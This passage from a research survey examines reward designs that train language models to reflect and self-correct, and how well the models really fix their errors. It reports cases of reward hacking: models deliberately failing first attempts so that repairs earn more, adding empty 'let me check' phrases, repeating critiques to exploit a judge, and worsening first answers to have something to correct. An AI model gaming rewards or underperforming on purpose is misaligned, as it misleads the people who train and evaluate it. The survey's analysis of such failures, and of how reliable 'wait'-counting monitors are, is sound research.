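The demonstrations mattered most, but dropping the effectiveness reward also lowered the score by 1.5 points. Wan and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the model needs a signal about the quality of its reflections. However, that reward is the only one that depends on whether the second solution is right, so the comparison mainly shows that rewarding the final answer helps. They did not test the reward for tags separately. In another control, the model made two passes without reflection, with a similar reward for the second, and scored 50.3%, hardly better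 than plain GRPO.

### ReflexiCoder's repeated cycles

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, extend this kind of reward to several rounds of revision. Their model, based on the open Qwen3-8B, writes a program and then one or more pairs of a reflection and a revised program. During training, tests give each program a score from r₀ for the first to rₙ for the last, where 1 means that it passes everything. At test time the model gets no feedback. If the response has the required structure, the reward is

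$$R = 1 + P(n)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}T + E\right)$$

and otherwise it is 0. P(n) is 1 for up to five cycles and shrinks after that. The other two terms are

$$T = \mathbf{1}[r_n = 1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t m_t, \qquad E = \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_n = 1]}{n} + \frac{r_n - r_0}{\max(1, n-1)}$$

The signal mₜ is close to 1 if revision t clearly improved the program and close to −1 if the revision clearly made the program worse. It is −1 if an imperfect program got no better and 0.05 if a perfect one stayed perfect. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are larger for later revisions. E is meant to reward efficiency.

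The following totals are for one cycle, where a failing program passes no tests.

| First program | Revised program | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 3.75 |
| Passes | Passes | 2.51 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.75 |
| Passes | Fails | −0.25 |

Jiang and colleagues write that the reward is highest when the first program is correct and needs only one brief round of polishing. But under their published formula and settings, a failed program followed by a repair earns 1.24 more than that. Failing twice and passing on the third try earns 3.02. Training also credits the first program with this reward, as it did for the models that learned to fail on purpose.

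It is unclear whether Jiang and colleagues' model deliberately failed on its first attempts. They report most of their scores without the instruction that triggers reflection. Without it, the model solved 94.5% of HumanEval in a single pass, up from 89.0% for Qwen3-8B, so it had not lost the ability to write correct programs. With the instruction, it scored 95.7% after revising, but they don't report how many of its first programs passed, which is where any deliberate failures would show.

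The model seems to reflect by routine. With the instruction, it reflected exactly once on each of the 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 in BigCodeBench. Jiang and colleagues call this disciplined, but a model that reflected when it had reason to should do so more often on BigCodeBench, where it gets only 37% of problems right, than on HumanEval, where it gets 96%. One cycle is also the smallest number for which the formula is defined, and a second cycle halves part of the efficiency reward.

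The ablations again used no reflection at test time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, removing the improvement signal mₜ lowered the score from 52.2% to 39.2%, and removing E lowered it to 42.4%. These terms apparently help the model write better programs in one pass, but that isn't evidence about self-correction.

### Counting reflective words

The most literal reward for reflection counts reflective words. *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to counter a side effect of rewarding short responses. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it, so researchers add a reward for short correct responses, but the model may then stop checking altogether. When Deng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model from early 2025, with a length reward, its use of reflective words on GSM8K fell from one every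 105 tokens to one every 814, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

Their remedy is a penalty based on the density D of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", where a cluster of these words counts once:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0, \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

A fifth of the training responses have a density below D₀.₂, which is one reflective word per 225 tokens. A response with one per 450 tokens loses 0.5. A response with none loses 1, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. Above D₀.₂, more reflective words don't increase the reward. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with up to 16,000 tokens per response.

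| Reward | Accuracy | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.4% | 100% |
| Correctness | 81.2% | 102% |
| Correctness and length | 77.4% | 51% |
| Correctness, length and reflection | 82.1% | 72% |

The reflection penalty prevented the loss of accuracy, but perhaps only because it kept responses from getting too short, rather than because it preserved reflection. Deng and colleagues report that with a length reward alone, accuracy began to drop once responses were shorter than about 70% of their original length. With the penalty, responses ended at 72% of their original length. A weaker length reward without the penalty might have shortened responses by the same amount and preserved accuracy as well.

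A stricter threshold of one reflective word per 157 tokens increased response length from 84% to 97% of the original without improving accuracy, which went from 81.6% to 81.0%. This comparison used an earlier form of the length reward. Deng and colleagues also trained a second model to cut off redundant checking, and found that the two methods partly counteracted each other. They acknowledge that the reward "indiscriminately encourages reflection", though in an appendix they attribute its success to discouraging responses with no reflection. The second description is fairer because the reward uses a threshold, although a 200-token solution can still avoid the penalty with a single "but".

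### "Let me check"

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for any response that contains a reflective phrase. If it correctly answers 3 to the remainder problem and then adds "Let me check. Yes, the answer is 3," it receives 1.1 without having checked anything.

GRPO enlarges the bonus of 0.1 because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If four attempts are all correct and one contains the phrase, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.025 and their standard deviation is 0.043, so the attempt with the phrase gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer among four would get. If all four attempts are wrong, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt with the phrase again gets 1.73. These groups would have no effect on the model without the bonus, but with it they train the model only to write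 the phrase, until every attempt contains it and the bonus cancels out. Such groups become more common as the model gets better at its training problems.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which cuts the phrase's advantage to 0.075, a tenth of what a lone correct answer gets. Training still reinforces the phrase, but now much less than it reinforces solving the problem.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a similar problem in an agent whose reward added points for desirable behaviours to points for correctness. At step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The collection argues that changing the reward weights only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct.

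*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains models to write critiques and rewards them for resembling human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also accounts for irrelevant points, but later in training the model repeated identical critiques. Responses became extremely long, and the critique reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judging model to check for repetition first.

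*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports a third case, in which models rewarded for correcting their answers after a challenge made their first answers worse, which gave them something to correct. The researchers now check for this in every run. First-answer accuracy did not fall in the reported runs, but they note that it rose even without the reward, so the check can't show that the reward was harmless.

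These cases show that when the reward allows it, models learn shortcuts similar to adding "let me check" to a finished answer, although none of the cases is exactly that.

Rewarding reflection only when the answer is correct solves part of the problem. It stops a model from getting reward for reflecting on wrong answers, which is how accuracy can fall while the reward rises. But the answer in the example above was correct, so the empty check would still receive the 0.1 reward.

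Stricter designs make the reward depend on what the reflection did. *OPERA* (2026) counts a reflective step only if it contains a listed keyword and makes a reference response more probable, and each further step adds less to the reward. This requires a reference response and an extra calculation for every step. The reward also does not depend on how much the probability rose, so an empty phrase that raises it slightly counts as much as a real correction.

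A language model can judge the reflection text instead. In *R2-Write* (2026), a method for open-ended writing, the judge scores each reflective passage 1 if it finds a problem and the revision follows from it, and −1 otherwise. These scores count only if the finished text is at least as good as a reference. *ReflectMT* (2026), on translation, has a judge rate the reflection and adds a reward if the translation changed and improved. "Let me check" would score badly with either judge. But judging takes extra computation for every response, and the repeated critiques show that models can learn to exploit a judge too. R2-Write's reward also favours finding problems, so a model may score higher by inventing a flaw than by confirming that a passage is fine.

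*M3-AD* (2026), on detecting defects in images of industrial products, penalizes reflection that doesn't help. Not reflecting gives a reward of zero. A reflection receives a positive reward if it corrects a wrong prediction, a larger penalty if it makes a right one wrong, and a small fixed penalty if it doesn't change whether the prediction is right.

The penalty also applies to checks that confirm a right answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for making a right answer wrong and −0.1 for no change, and that the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. If half its answers are wrong, reflecting on everything earns about 0.05 per answer. If only a tenth are wrong, it loses about 0.1 per answer. The model will learn to reflect on doubtful answers if it can identify them, and to stop reflecting if it can't.

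## Whether trained models correct their own errors

Claims about trained models often conflate higher accuracy, more frequent reflection, and reflection that causes corrections. Benchmark scores are evidence only of accuracy, and counts of reflective words are evidence only of how often a model reflects. To show that reflection causes corrections, researchers have to compare a model's answers before and after it reflects, or intervene in its reasoning and see how the model responds.

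### Satori's scores

Shen and colleagues mainly compare Satori with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model on far more demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of these 7-billion-parameter models from 2024 and early 2025. The "without reflection" column shows results for the version of Satori trained without *reflect* and *explore* steps.

| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Without reflection | Satori | Satori, second round |
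|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 95.2 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| MATH500 (500) | 83.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 41.6 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 62.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Average | 59.9 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 64.4 |

Satori solves about 47 more competition problems than the Qwen model and about 26 fewer of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Its lead on OlympiadBench is a little under two standard errors and its deficit on GSM8K is a little over two, so the evidence that Satori is worse on easy problems is about as strong as the evidence that it is better on hard ones.

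Satori was trained only on mathematics, but it averages 60.4% on six benchmarks of logic, code, common sense, tables and science. The Qwen mathematics model averages 52.5%, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averages 62.5%. Coming this close to a general model is a good result, but the scores don't show that reflection produced it.

Comparing Satori with the version without reflection is a better test of that. Satori solves about 40 more of the 2,563 mathematics problems, a difference of roughly one and a half standard errors, and most of the difference is on OlympiadBench. But the two versions may differ in more than their demonstrations. Satori's restart states end with the *reflect* token, which the other version never learned to use, so the other version's restarts can't have worked in the same way.

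The second round, which dropped the restarts, raised the average by another 1.8 points. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so three extra problems on AMC and AIME account for almost all of that rise. In total, the second-round model solves about 15 more of the 2,563 problems than the first-round model. Shen and colleagues think returning to the base model helps training escape a policy it can no longer improve. They report how reflection changed Satori's answers only for the first round, so the second-round results are evidence about accuracy but not about self-correction.

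### The direction of Satori's changes

For Satori's unprompted second attempts, Shen and colleagues report what share of the changes in correctness went from wrong to right.

| Test set | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 20.6% | 61.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 34.4% | 57.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, mostly science | 40.8% | 53.5% |

These percentages don't show how often answers changed, which determines how much accuracy improved. If a share c of all answers changes in correctness, and a share s of those changes is from wrong to right, the net gain in accuracy is

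$$cs - c(1-s) = c(2s-1)$$

With s at 61%, the gain is 0.22c, which would be about 2 problems out of 500 if 10 answers changed and 22 if 100 did.

However, a share that rounds to 61.0% requires at least 41 changed answers. If Shen and colleagues used one response per problem, as in the rest of their evaluation, reflection changed the correctness of at least 41 of the 500 answers. With exactly 41 changes, Satori would have corrected 25 answers and made 16 wrong, a net gain of nine. By the same reasoning, at least 34 answers changed before reinforcement learning. With exactly 34 changes, the model would have corrected 7 and made 27 wrong.

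Even with these minimum counts, the rise from 20.6% to 61.0% is almost four standard errors, so reinforcement learning clearly made Satori's revisions better on MATH500. It is less certain that the revisions became useful, because 25 fixes and 16 breaks is only about 1.4 standard errors from an even split. Larger counts would strengthen the evidence.

The share also depends on first-answer accuracy, because a model with few wrong answers has little to fix. In terms of the fix rate f, the break rate b and first-answer accuracy a₁,

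$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{(1-a_1)\,f}{a_1\,b}$$

On MATH500, the left side rose from 0.26 to 1.56. The fix rate therefore rose sixfold relative to the break rate if first-answer accuracy stayed the same, and by more if first answers improved. The corresponding increases were 2.6-fold on OlympiadBench and 1.7-fold on MMLU-Pro, so some of the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data.

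### What models do after their first answer

Satori's second attempts are fairly easy to find because a special token introduces them. Most reasoning models write one long text that may contain several answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find these answers. It read each solution line by line and listed every line that gave an answer, without judging whether the answer was right. A rule-based checker then graded the answers, and the paper counted everything after the first answer as reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of 426 extracted answers, and other language models and prompts located the first answer in similar places.

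The study covered eight reasoning models from 2025, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each made 3,427 attempts at problems from five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and in most cases under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, followed the same pattern.

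The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because its denominator includes every reflection on an answer that was already right, and one attempt can contain many reflections. Stopping the model at its first answer is a better test. Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small detector to identify the first answer and end the reasoning there.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Wrong answers rescued by continuing |
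|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 14% |

The last column shows the gain from continuing divided by the share of answers that were wrong when the model stopped. On MATH500, 5.6% of answers were wrong at that point, and continuing raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. These gains are net, so the model corrected a larger share of its errors if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. But the detector may sometimes have stopped the model at an intermediate result, which would make continuing look more useful. With that caveat, Qwen3-8B seems to correct a substantial minority of its wrong first answers, and perhaps half on the easiest benchmark. Stopping early saved 30% of the tokens, so most of the text it removed was still redundant.

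### What reflection-rich training data improves

Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from solutions that keep checking an answer. They cut long, correct solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. All six datasets had 28 million tokens, so the one with six answers per solution covered about half as many questions as the one with a single answer (3,405 against 6,754).

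The models trained on six answers per solution were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per attempt. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

The models had little chance to learn correction from these data, because the solutions ended with a right answer wherever they were cut, and the added reflections only confirmed it. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction, from none to all. This made no consistent difference, so imitating corrections apparently didn't teach these models to make them. After a wrong answer, Llama's next answer was right 5.0% of the time with no corrections in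 the data and 5.3% with corrections in every solution. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

Even if each reflection has only about a 5% chance of fixing a mistake, repeated reflection can fix more of them. If the chances were independent, five reflections would fix a mistake 23% of the time. In practice, a model that repeats the same wrong answer is probably less likely to abandon it later.

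Kang and colleagues found a similar result with reinforcement learning. They compared two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. Both had already learned to reflect from reasoning traces. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Correction may have improved a little, since the models had fewer wrong first answers to fix and still gained slightly more from reflection. But nearly all of the extra accuracy came from better first answers.

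### Harder problems draw more reflection

Comparing the accuracy of answers with and without reflection can mislead, because a model may reflect more on problems it is likely to get wrong. Reflective answers could then be less accurate on average even if reflection always helped. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, found that distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 used more human-like, self-reflective wording on harder problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrong responses averaged 8,206 characters and correct ones 4,965, a difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the questions.

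Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing responses to the same question. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

That is a weaker result than finding that reflection doesn't help. If reflection had no effect, the reflective group would still be more accurate by chance on about half of the questions where the two groups differ. The "no more accurate" count also includes questions that the model always answers correctly, where the two groups tie.

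Attempts at the same question aren't equal either. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts go smoothly, contain no reflection and are right 90% of the time. In the other 40, the model runs into trouble and reflects, which raises their success rate from 30% to 50%. The reflective attempts then look much worse than the others (50% against 90%), although reflection made eight more of them correct.

The relation between reflection and difficulty also depends on what counts as reflection. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier benchmarks than on AIME, because the models reached a first answer sooner on the easier ones and then kept checking it. Their definition excludes everything before the first answer, so it would not count a model noticing halfway through that 192 does not leave remainder 1 and correcting the error before answering. Some of the most useful corrections may happen before the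 first answer, so the gain from later reflections is not the whole contribution of self-correction.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of reasoning. They examined more than a million solutions from hundreds of training checkpoints in three domains. These shifts were rare, did not become more frequent with training, and seldom improved accuracy. This doesn't contradict the growing word counts in DeepSeek's training run, since a model can write "wait" more often without changing its approach more often.

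The researchers also triggered shifts artificially when the model's entropy was high, meaning it spread its probability over many possible continuations, and this reliably improved accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of naturally occurring reflections because the researchers chose when the shifts happened. Reconsidering can evidently help, but the models rarely do it unprompted when it would help.

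### Planting an error

Another way to handle the difficulty objection is to give the model two copies of the same partial solution, one correct and one with a planted mistake. Any systematic difference in how the model continues must then come from the mistake. Essential AI's tests on pretraining checkpoints used only the copy with the mistake, while *Inherited, Not Invented* used both.

For each problem, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The *hit rate* is how often it appears after an error, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it appears when there is none. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c:

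$$d' = z(\text{hit}) - z(\text{false alarm}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hit}) + z(\text{false alarm})\big]$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model writes "wait" equally often with and without an error, d′ is 0. A lower c means the model writes "wait" more readily overall.

The main test followed OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through zero-RL. Before this training, its hit rate was 47.1% and its false-alarm rate was 19.9%. The corresponding z values are −0.073 and −0.845, which give a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46.

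| "Wait" in OLMo-3 | Before zero-RL | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Zero-RL made the model use "wait" more readily and made the word a more sensitive signal of errors. A general increase in the word's use can't explain the whole change. If d′ had stayed at 0.77, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 45%, but the actual rate was 25.4%. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would instead lose its connection to errors as it became more common.

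Reinforcement learning changed the signal much less when it followed fine-tuning. Kou and colleagues measured this with a wider set of words that includes "hmm" and "actually". Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter model. By the same measure, zero-RL raised sensitivity from 0.57 to 1.09.

A model scores a hit in this test if it writes "Wait, let me check" and then confirms the false sum, but not if it silently replaces the sum, so the hit rate doesn't measure corrections. The planted errors are all arithmetical, and a model may handle them differently from its own mistakes, which it gave enough probability to generate. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls language models' difficulty with correcting themselves a "self-correction blind spot". The planted-error results show that OLMo-3 got better at reacting to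 mistakes, but not how many it corrects.

### Automated judges of revision

Researchers often use a language model to count actual revisions because checking thousands of solutions by hand would take a long time. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against a panel of ten annotators with doctoral-level training. The panel agreed on labels for 60 sentences, some from OLMo-3 before zero-RL and some from late in zero-RL. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

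| Labels from | Before zero-RL | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revision became much more common according to the panel and gpt-oss-20b, but half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because Qwen labeled many sentences in the original model's text as revisions when the panel did not. Qwen's overall agreement with the panel was only slightly lower than gpt-oss-20b's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge can label most sentences correctly and still get the trend wrong if its errors are more common at one stage of training.

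With only 60 sentences, the human figures are rough too. The 95% interval for the later one runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

They had the same difficulty in another experiment, which inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the model would revise them. According to the Qwen judge, the model after zero-RL revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% after the neutral word "Next,". But in a check of 40 such continuations, the judge identified only 27% of the revisions that the human panel saw. An automatic detector of changed numbers did no better, since another model confirmed only 5 of the 50 changes the detector flagged. The experiment therefore can't settle whether inserting "Wait," makes the model revise correct steps.

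Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to count verification and backtracking, and Li and Cai used one to measure how often agents recovered from mistakes. These models may have been accurate, but small differences between training stages or methods need a human check before readers rely heavily on them. This is less of a problem for final answers to mathematics problems, which a rule can grade. Kang and colleagues used a language model only to locate the answers.

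### Reading "wait" as a sign of doubt

Some monitoring tools treat words such as "wait" as evidence that a model is uncertain or has noticed a mistake. The planted-error rates show how reliable that evidence is. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 steps, 100 of them with an error, and the model responds to them as OLMo-3 did in the test.

| | Before zero-RL | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors followed by "wait" (of 100) | 47 | 74 |
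| Correct steps followed by "wait" (of 900) | 179 | 229 |
| Share of flagged steps that contain an error | 21% | 24% |
| Share of unflagged steps that contain an error | 7% | 4% |

More than three quarters of the flagged steps are correct in both cases because correct steps are much more common than incorrect ones. After zero-RL, the monitor catches 27 more errors, but someone has to check 77 more flagged steps. The absence of "wait" also becomes stronger evidence that a step is correct.

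A monitor's precision could still fall as the model improves. If the trained model made only 50 errors in 1,000 steps, 13% of flagged steps would contain an error, despite the higher sensitivity. Kou and colleagues planned to compare monitors before and after training but did not run that experiment, so these figures are projections from the planted-error test.

How often a model writes "wait" also depends on factors other than doubt. After zero-RL, OLMo-3 wrote it about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 1.0, but 76.5 times at 0.6, where its word choice is less random. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, the count rose from 10 to 36. The earlier solution used the word to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The later one also used it to restate facts that were never in doubt, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

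A fixed threshold for "too many waits" would therefore mean different things for different versions of the same model, and even for one version at different settings. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what "wait" indicates on the exact checkpoint being monitored, which their planted-error test can do without human labels. A monitor that counts waits would still be useless for models that hardly ever write the word, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B.
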